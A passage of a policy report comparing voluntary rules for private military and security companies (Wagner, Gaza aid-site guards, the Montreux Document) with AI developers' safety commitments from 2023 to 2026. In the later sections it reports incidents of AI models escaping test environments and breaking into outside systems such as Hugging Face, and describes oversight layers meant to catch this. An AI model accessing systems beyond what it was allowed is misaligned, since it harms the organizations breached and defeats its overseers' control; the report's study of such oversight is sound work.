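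*The New Humanitarian Actors* (Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic, 2026) reports that the accusations against Wagner include mass executions, torture and attacks on civilians in several African countries. In one of the worst cases, the UN human rights office concluded in 2023 that Malian soldiers and foreign military personnel had killed at least 500 people in Moura, central Mali, over five days in March 2022. The office did not name the foreigners, but the US government identified them as Wagner fighters.

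Prigozhin died in a plane crash in August 2023, and Russia's defense ministry moved much of his African business into a new force, Africa Corps, which it controls directly. When Wagner announced in June 2025 that it was leaving Mali, Africa Corps stayed. The change made Russia's legal responsibility clearer. A government is responsible for a company that acts on its instructions, but outsiders may struggle to prove that it gave any. Its responsibility is much easier to prove when the fighters belong to its own armed forces.

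Russia took no part in drafting the Montreux Document and has never joined it. Joining would have added no legal duty, but it would have given other participants a forum to raise Wagner's conduct. The Code offered even less leverage over Wagner, because Wagner never signed it. The Association therefore had no membership to withdraw, and the governments that hired Wagner did not ask for membership.

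Gabriel Lüchinger, an official at the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, has rejected the idea that Wagner discredits the Montreux Document. He argued that particular events have always influenced regulation in this field and that smaller local companies provide most security services. He is right about the market, and a guard company in Nairobi can benefit from better rules whatever Wagner does in Mali. But the document is mainly about armed conflict, where one force like Wagner can do more harm than thousands of shop guards.

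### American guards at Gaza's aid sites

The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation (GHF), an American organization with Israeli and US backing, opened its first food distribution site in Gaza on 26 May 2025. Israel had let in no food or medicine for the previous two and a half months, saying that Hamas was stealing aid from the UN's system. GHF ran four sites, compared with the 400 the UN had run earlier. Two American companies did most of the work. Safe Reach Solutions (SRS) managed the sites, and UG Solutions supplied the armed guards.

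Both companies were new. Jameson Govoni, a former US special forces soldier, founded UG Solutions in 2023, and SRS launched publicly in January 2025. Samuels (2025) reported in *Who Are the Opaque US Military Contractors* that SRS's chief executive, Phil Reilly, had spent 29 years at the CIA and later worked for Constellis, the successor to Blackwater.

SRS and UG Solutions had already worked in Gaza during the ceasefire of early 2025, when UG Solutions offered veterans at least $1,100 a day to staff a checkpoint, according to Landay and Roston. The United States, Egypt and Qatar jointly selected SRS for that operation, with the consent of Israel and Hamas. The Montreux Document, which the United States helped to draft, advises governments to examine a bidder's past conduct, but SRS had almost no past conduct to examine.

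In July 2025 two UG Solutions contractors, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that guards used bullets, stun grenades and pepper spray at nearly every distribution, even when nobody posed a threat (*U.S. contractors say their colleagues are firing live ammo*, 2025). They also said that the company had not tested whether guards could handle a gun safely, and that draft rules on the use of force arrived three days after distributions began. Internal messages recorded 37 stun grenades, 27 rubber-and-smoke projectiles and 60 cans of pepper spray at a single distribution in June. According to an internal SRS report, aid seekers were injured at 31% of distributions over two weeks.

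In one video, someone says "I think you hit one" after a burst of at least 15 shots. The video does not show who fired or at what. An audio expert concluded that the shots came from close to the microphone, and neither he nor a second expert found signs of tampering. The Associated Press could not independently verify the contractors' accounts.

NDTV's *American Mercenaries In Gaza*, citing the BBC, reports that at least 40 of 320 guards the company hired were current or former members of an American biker club, the Infidels. Responsible Statecraft reports at least 10.

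Most of the killing happened outside the sites. The UN counted 2,613 people who died while seeking aid in Gaza during GHF's five months of operation, with most of the deaths and injuries near GHF sites. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic attributes most of the killings around the sites to Israeli soldiers, who it says fired on crowds to control them. Israel's military says its soldiers fired to address threats and quell crowds. As at the North Mara mine, an inspector who checked only the private guards would have missed the deadlier force nearby.

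SRS said there had been no serious injuries at its sites. It said guards had fired live rounds only in scattered incidents in the early days, into the ground and away from civilians, to get their attention. UG Solutions said it checked recruits' references, backgrounds and weapons skills. GHF announced an immediate investigation and then denied the allegations, according to the Associated Press's *Organization denies AP report*.

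Four members of Congress wrote to both chief executives on 31 July 2025, in a letter published by Rep. Castro's office (2025). They warned that the guards could face prosecution under US laws on war crimes, torture and forced deportation. They also asked about the guards' rules of engagement and relationship with Israeli officers. If Israeli officials were giving the guards orders, as the letter alleged, Israel might be responsible for what the guards did as well as for its own soldiers.

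### What the Association could have done

If the contractors' allegations are true, the guards' conduct would breach the Code's rules on force and weapons training. But the Code applies only to companies that accept it, and there is no public evidence that UG Solutions or SRS ever belonged to the Association. UG Solutions denies being a private military contractor, according to NDTV's *Inside An American Mercenary Group Accused Of War Crimes In Gaza*. Montreux's definition would still cover it, but a company can stay out of the Association by not applying, whether or not it meets that definition.

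The Association accepts complaints only against members and affiliates, and appears to have published no finding about either company. If the companies had been members, it could have demanded an explanation and perhaps suspended them. A site visit would have been much harder, because the sites were in zones that the Israeli military controlled and journalists could not enter.

GHF's funders had more influence over it than the Association did. The Association's *Recommendations for Humanitarian Organisations Contracting Private Security Providers* (2022), written for the war in Ukraine, advised donors to make sure that aid groups chose guards by international standards such as certification or membership. The US government, a member of the Association, pledged $30 million to GHF in June 2025. The State Department required membership from companies that guarded its own diplomats, but no similar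 condition on the GHF money has come to light.

Palestinian NGOs argued that GHF's whole model contradicted the principles of the Montreux Document, according to PNGO Portal (2025). The document has no body that could rule on this claim. It also doesn't fit the case well, because many of its good practices assume that a government signs the security contract, and in Gaza a private foundation stood between the governments and the guards.

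GHF closed in November 2025, after the October ceasefire, but UG Solutions kept looking for work. In February 2026 the company said it had sent proposals to the Board of Peace, the US-led body for Gaza's reconstruction. It was also recruiting for possible work in Syria's oil and gas sector. Magid and Ayyub (2026), in *US firm in Gaza aid program, criticized by UN, in talks*, reported that nothing was final. The company said aid organizations and businesses were also seeking its help, so by its own account the allegations had not driven clients away.

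### Non-members, former members and instruments of the state

The simplest gap in coverage is that many companies never join the Association. UG Solutions appears to be one of them. Swissinfo described the Association's share of the market as small when it had 117 member companies, and by April 2026 it still had fewer than 200. Buyers can narrow this gap by requiring membership, as many have in Iraq. An AI developer that refused to sign a testing commitment would similarly be free to carry on until a customer or a law required testing.

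A company can also join, get into trouble and leave. The clearest example, Blackwater, predates the Code of Conduct Association. In October 2007, weeks after the Nisour Square shootings, an American trade body, the International Peace Operations Association, began to review whether Blackwater had followed the trade body's code of conduct. Blackwater resigned within days, and the State Department renewed its Iraq contract the following April. No similar case involving the Code of Conduct Association is publicly known, but that Association's summaries don't name the companies it terminates, so an outsider would struggle to find one. A client could prevent companies from leaving mid-contract without consequence by requiring membership for the whole contract, instead of checking it only when companies bid.

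Neither remedy works when a state uses a company as its instrument, because the state wants the conduct that the Code forbids. Wagner is the extreme case, but the problem also arises when a government hires a company openly. In March 2025 Haiti's transitional government hired Vectus Global, a company led by Blackwater's founder, Erik Prince, to help police fight the gangs that control most of the capital. By January 2026, 141 drone strikes by units that Vectus supported had reportedly killed at least 1,243 people. According to the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic, the dead included 17 children and at least 43 adults with no gang affiliation.

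The State Department had given Vectus an export license for this work, so both the government that hired the company and the one that licensed it had approved its role. The Montreux Document relies on these governments to restrain a company, and it provides no other check if they decide that the strikes are worth the deaths.

### The proposed UN treaty

The UN Working Group on the use of mercenaries, a panel of independent experts, has reported summary executions, torture, sexual violence and disappearances involving private military and security companies. It wants a treaty because voluntary rules let companies and governments decide whether to accept any duties. In 2010 it gave the UN Human Rights Council a draft convention that would have barred states from outsourcing functions including combat, arrests and the interrogation of detainees. The draft also provided for national licensing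 and an international committee to review states' conduct and receive complaints. The Montreux Document has no such committee and rules out only outsourcing that existing law already forbids.

The Council responded by creating an intergovernmental working group to consider a framework, including the option of a legally binding one. Thirty-two states voted in favor, 12 voted against and three abstained. Russia, which would later finance Wagner, voted in favor. The opponents included France, Japan, and the two states with the most large security companies, the United States and the United Kingdom.

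A new working group took over in 2017. Its mandate is to write the framework "without prejudging the nature thereof" (UN, 2022). This wording postpones the main dispute, over whether the framework will be binding, so governments that oppose a treaty can still negotiate the contents.

According to ICoCA (2025), the July 2024 version covered licensing and oversight, standards for companies' operations, grievance procedures and public transparency. These subjects overlap heavily with those in Montreux and the Code. But if the text became a treaty, a participating government could no longer choose which practices to adopt. It would have to run a licensing system, for example, and other parties could accuse it of breaking the law if it didn't.

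Governments discussed that version in April 2025. The EU Council's human rights working party had a fifth draft before it in November, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Fifth draft Instrument on an International Regulatory Framework* (2025). The working group has since held a seventh session and produced a revised fifth draft, but it has not finished the text or decided whether it will be binding.

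Some critics want the draft to go further. *Weapons, Private Military and Security Companies, and International Law* (Mosidze, 2025) analyzes how the draft treats weapons, and the paper's publisher, Geneva Academy, calls for stronger rules against their spread. The campaign group Privacy International objects in *PI's recommendations to amend draft instrument on private military and security companies* that the draft does not adequately cover surveillance.

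Gaza shows why surveillance matters. One contractor told the Associated Press that some cameras at the aid sites used facial recognition, and that Israeli soldiers watched the results alongside American analysts. SRS denied gathering intelligence or ever using biometrics. Opinio Juris' *The Cost of Aid* (2025) argues that the existing rules date from an "era of guards and guns". The Code has the same weakness, and the Association is still considering whether to revise it for new technology.

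### Whether a treaty was ever attainable

Defenders of the Swiss approach reply that soft law was attainable when a treaty was not, and the timing supports them. Montreux and the Code each took less than three years. Intergovernmental work on a binding option began in 2010 and, 16 years later, has still not produced a treaty. Without the voluntary texts, the Association's members would have had no common rules during those years.

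This is a good defense of what Switzerland did in 2008, but a weaker reason to oppose a treaty now. A treaty was out of reach partly because the governments with the most influence over the industry didn't want one, so when they call it unrealistic, they are partly describing their own position. States can also pursue both approaches. In an appeal for support, ICoCA (2022) predicted that it would probably become "an integral complementary mechanism" to any treaty.

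A treaty would help most with companies that never join a voluntary scheme, because a state that ratified it would have to license them anyway. If the United States had ratified one before 2025, it would have had to oversee UG Solutions' work in Gaza, although the Vectus license suggests it might still have approved that work. A treaty would probably have made little difference to Wagner, because Russia could have refused to ratify it, and the laws of war that already bound Russia did not stop it from financing the group.

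## AI developers' promises from 2023 to 2025 and how far they were kept

No treaty covers AI testing either. Between 2023 and 2025, governments relied mainly on three sets of voluntary promises, made to the White House, at a summit in Seoul, and under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (the EU code). Nobody oversaw the first two. The EU code helps companies comply with the AI Act, a law the European Commission has been able to enforce against model developers since August 2026.

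### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Most of the later signatories, such as Adobe, IBM and Palantir, were not trying to build the most capable models.

The main testing commitment was red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find what harm it could do. Companies promised that both their own staff and outsiders would test for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, a model's ability to act autonomously, and risks to society. They also promised to share information about dangers with governments and one another, to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. The remaining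 commitments covered labeling AI-generated audio and images, publishing each model's capabilities and limits, researching risks to society, and applying AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitments covered fewer models than they seemed to. The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, so a company launching a model slightly weaker than the market leader had not promised to test it. In September the White House changed this to cover models more powerful than the company's own best. That still excluded any new model less powerful overall than the company's best, however dangerous it was in one field.

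The White House set up no way to monitor the companies, and a company that broke a promise faced no penalty except bad publicity. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place.

### What the companies could show by the end of 2024

The best record of this period is the peer-reviewed study by Wang and colleagues. They used the wording of the eight commitments to split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each indicator. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

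The team counted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. A zero could therefore mean that a company had done nothing or that it had not disclosed what it did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting.

The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

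All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which is unsurprising because this also helps sell the models. Labeling AI-generated content had the highest average score of any commitment, at 92%, but half of the companies made no audio or image models and got credit without having anything to label. The other eight still averaged 84%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven had published no evidence for any of the three indicators, and none met all three. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the scores they list for individual companies fit only the lower figure. Secrecy may explain part of the low score, since a detailed account of security measures could help a thief. The score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was also low, at 34%, and eight companies scored zero. Secrecy is a poor explanation for that result,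 because a reward program works only if outsiders know about it.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed their models for every risk named in the commitments. They were also the only two to get credit for sharing information with the government, because each had signed an agreement giving the US AI Safety Institute access to its models. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum to share information, just for belonging to the institute's consortium.

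The government figure has improved since then. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. At least four of the 16 signatories of the White House commitments would therefore probably meet the indicator now. xAI is not counted because it never signed them.

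Some promises were too vague to score strictly. The companies committed "generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, for example, so any constructive step earned credit. Meta earned the point on children by working with two child-safety organizations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms makes it harder to detect child abuse.

The study can't show how much the commitments changed anyone's behavior. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores. These companies probably already had larger safety programs and might have scored well without promising anything.

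### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. This group was more international than the White House one and included Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral AI from France, two organizations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Four more companies had joined by early 2025.

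At Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet done so. The British technology department said the Seoul agreements of May 2024 "speak for themselves" when the magazine asked whether voluntary commitments were enough.

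AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text of the Seoul commitments, which go further than the White House commitments. Companies agree to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agree to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and to explain how they would stay below them. If they can't keep a risk below its threshold, they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all.

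Each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. It should consider results from outside evaluators, but only "as appropriate". It can withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to an extent not justified by the benefit to society. It should still give the withheld details to trusted bodies such as its home government.

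The commitments have no inspector, complaints procedure or penalty. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed them but said that governments would have to add regulation.

### Who published a safety framework

One easily checked promise from Seoul was that every signatory would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Many did so at the last minute. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 all released theirs around the time of the summit, according to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*.

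In March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which tracks the signatories, still listed twelve in December, the latest full count available. The table shows where the 20 companies stood that December.

| Framework | Signed in May 2024 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
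| Something narrower | IBM, Samsung | |
| None | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Ten of the original 16 companies had therefore kept the promise. IBM had only summarized its existing AI policies, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The deadline seems to have prompted companies to publish as the summit approached, but those that missed it had still not kept the promise ten months later. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest frontier developers, including some of these companies, to publish a safety framework and follow it.

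The count is also a poor measure of quality. At the Paris summit, Lisa Soder of the think tank Interface complained that the documents were full of phrases such as "we may decide". Cohere's vice president of research, Sara Hooker, said that her company's framework centered on privacy, security and the use of data in many languages, while others dealt with what she called more "sci fi" long-term risks. *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* (Hersey, 2025) reports both remarks. Cohere's document counts towards the twelve, although the risks it emphasizes are not obviously the severe ones that the Seoul text refers to.

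*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the frameworks of all twelve developers. A company that combined its peers' best practices would get only slightly more than half the available points, but about three times the median score. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying measures that a competitor already uses.

It is harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recorded Anthropic and xAI as having implemented most of theirs, based on the companies' own survey answers. It could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented theirs (*Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025)). Eight months later, reviewers for the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade for safety overall. The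 index covers much more than the framework, so the two findings don't contradict each other, but they are a reason to be careful with self-reported compliance.

Under the Seoul text, companies can also rewrite their frameworks if they explain the changes publicly, which is sensible when the science is moving quickly. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and November 2026. Changes that make a safeguard depend on what competitors do are more worrying. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Seoul promise not to deploy a model with intolerable risks had no such exception.

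### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation of a breach concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available to the public in March 2025 but did not publish its model card, the equivalent of a system card, until about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments.

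Google had said in the spring that the March version was experimental and that it had already tested the model. In reply to the letter, it said that it was fulfilling its Seoul commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

Both sides could find support in the text. Google had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations, and people were already using this one. But the Seoul commitments set a deadline only for the safety framework, and they do not specify when a company must report on an individual model or whether an experimental release counts. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right. The Association's procedure rarely produces a finding about what guards did, but it would have given the complainants a body to receive their letter.

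### Chinese companies

Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original Seoul signatories. Two other Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later. None of the three had published a safety framework by December 2025. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the most important Chinese developers, never signed.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works closely with a government research institute. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team models before release, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their safety practices.

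These duties resemble the White House commitments more than the Seoul ones, because the companies did not have to set thresholds or promise to hold back a model that crossed them. No study like Wang and colleagues' appears to have scored how well the 17 companies kept these commitments. DeepSeek was one of the three developers that failed the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, along with xAI and Mistral.

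In July 2026 the same government institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, launched a testing initiative at a UN summit in Geneva. Tanner and colleagues describe it as a call for organizations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarks. The initiative suggests that Chinese institutions are willing to discuss test methods internationally, but it does not commit any developer to testing a model.

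### How the EU code relates to the AI Act

The AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Every provider must document its models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most advanced models, which the act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

These duties bind a company whether or not it signs the EU code. Signing gives the company a recognized way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way, which is likely to involve more paperwork and less certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that when the Commission endorsed the code, signatories could also expect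 lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Swiss law, by contrast, requires the companies it covers to sign the private security Code.

Thirteen independent experts drafted the EU code. The head of the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, said that more than a thousand organizations took part. These organizations could comment on drafts but had no vote, unlike civil society groups in the Association. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

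The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) gives the developers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama as examples.

The safety chapter has the most demanding testing duties of the three texts:

- Signatories must evaluate their models for at least four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation.
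- They must send the AI Office a report on the risks, tests and safeguards when they put a model on the EU market.
- They must bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

The public may see much less than the AI Office does, because signatories need to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

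### Who signed the EU code

Kroet (2025) reported that the Commission's first list had 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. By September 2026 the list was down to 21, but the large developers had all stayed on it.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). xAI signed only the safety chapter and accused the rest of the code of "overreach", according to TechInformed. No Chinese company signed. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to join.

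Whether a company has signed a safety code is a poor guide to how safe it is. Meta rose to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index without signing the EU code, while Mistral, which had signed both the Seoul commitments and the full EU code, came last. Refusing to sign did not free Meta from testing its models, because the law still covers them in Europe. A private security company that stays out of the Association usually has no equivalent duty.

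### Enforcement since August 2026

In the first year that the act applied to these models, the Commission could not punish providers that broke the rules. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order companies to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw models. Fines can now reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

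A serious incident had just shown why such powers might matter. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the break-in from a company blog post. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations, and in September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

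The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most advanced models got extra questions about their safety duties. More than 30 providers received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the technology blog TIC's en la Web. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a scientific adviser to support model testing.

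On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this threat as new in connection with specific incidents.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the EU AI Office documents about their incidents, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews for this, also reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

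It is uncertain whether the act covers these incidents. It places duties on companies that put models on the EU market, but these models broke into other organizations' systems during the developers' own tests. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) both report doubts on this point. If those doubts are correct, the EU's strongest powers would apply only after the stage at which some of the most serious known failures have happened.

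By 6 December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). There is no public record of a fine or a recall so far. Four months is too short to judge the system, but the AI Office has already questioned companies that it can fine for misleading answers, a power the Association lacks.

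### Which promises companies kept

Companies most often kept promises that also served their business, such as reporting what a model can do. They did much less to invite outsiders to find flaws, which costs money and can embarrass the company.

Developers were also more likely to keep a promise if it had a deadline and a visible result. Most of the original Seoul signatories delivered the frameworks they had promised, which were due by a set date and could be seen by outsiders. Promises about continuing conduct, such as guarding model weights, had no deadline and produced nothing outsiders could see.

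Competition probably matters most for promises that could delay a release. Wildeford compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where all would benefit if everyone was careful but each gains by cutting corners while the others are careful. At a panel in February 2026, the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh said that the heads of leading companies claim they would like to do more on safety but feel unable to because of competition (Digital Watch's *How the EU's GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* (2026)). Executives have an interest in blaming their rivals, but OpenAI's clause about other developers' safeguards is consistent with their claim. No company appears to have publicly abandoned a model because of its promise at Seoul, so the most important commitment remains largely untested.

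Wildeford also sees some value in weak promises. Once most of an industry follows a practice, a court may treat it as part of reasonable care, and a company that ignored it could lose a negligence case. Legislators can also see whether a practice works before they require it, as California did with safety frameworks.

Promises to governments also seem to work better when a specific agency has a right to receive something, as the US AI Safety Institute did under its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

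## The White House commitment and the Paris Call of 2026

Two more voluntary agreements followed in the autumn of 2026, after several developers admitted that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. President Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House on 29 September. On 9 November, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies to sign both.

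### How the Joint Commitment came about

The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Some reports call the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term that Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use instead of "artificial intelligence".

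Zuckerberg seems to have been the main author of the Joint Commitment, as first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). The idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg discussed it with Huang and sent a draft to the other executives before they met Trump for lunch. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the wording. The Joint Commitment took about a week to draft, compared with 22 months for the private security Code. Civil society groups had a say in the Code, but there is no sign that the Joint Commitment's drafters consulted anyone outside the industry and the administration.

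The White House had political reasons to hurry. Midterm elections were five weeks away, and 73% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In the same poll, 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. But on the day of the signing, Trump promised that he would "never stifle" the technology's growth.

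Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Their reasons are not clear.

### The four layers of control

The companies agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The areas to watch include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
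2. **An internal checking team.** This team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the same controls work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors. They also make sure that the company fixes any problems.

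Large banks organize their risk management in much the same way. The arrangement gives a warning several routes to people who can act on it. A safety team that finds a problem shortly before a release may lose the argument with the product team, but directors can overrule both teams.

The promise about hacking is the most specific of these duties, because it commits companies to a result, while the rest mostly commit them to a process. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, points out that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside a test. Another such incident would be a fairly clear breach of this promise.

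The external auditor assesses only whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A developer with weak monitoring that worked as designed could pass. The management certificates that security companies obtain have the same limitation. An outside evaluator could do much more, such as testing the model for dangerous capabilities, but the third layer does not require it. The four layers also do not specify who pays the auditor, how much access the auditor gets or whether the public sees any findings. Anthropic already goes further in its work with METR, which publishes its main conclusions.

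The value of the board committee depends on who chooses the directors. At Meta, Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he chooses the directors who are supposed to check management.

None of the four layers contains a threshold at which a company would have to stop. In the Seoul commitments, all six companies had promised to set such thresholds and hold back any model that exceeded them. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) also reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously committed to them.

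The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. That could eventually matter more than the four layers, but the Joint Commitment has no timeline or penalties.

### What "morally binding" meant

Trump told reporters that the agreement would be "morally binding". He seems to have meant that the executives had publicly given their word and that their standing made it worth something. He said that "the biggest people in the world" had signed it and called it "almost like a constitution, in a way". Unlike a constitution, the Joint Commitment creates no legal duty for courts to enforce.

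Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump said it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they were so complex. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who used AI for harm. Catching them is useful, but it does not deal with a developer that skips a test or ignores its auditor.

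Trump left the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) off his list of agencies, although it may be the one best placed to use the agreement. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it could bring a case against a developer that advertised independent audits that never took place, even though the promise to have them was voluntary.

Academics were divided over the agreement. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society said only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm.

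The record of private security supports Jia and Pascal. The Association rarely punishes anyone, even though it has an inspector, a complaints procedure and the power to expel members. The Joint Commitment has none of these. Even two of its signatories made modest claims for it. Zuckerberg called it "a start", and Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

Liability may put more pressure on developers in the meantime. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit in California over its models' break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

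### The promised overseer and committee

At the signing, Trump said he would consult the industry and then name someone within days to oversee the agreement. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", though The Straits Times reports that he was only considering this.

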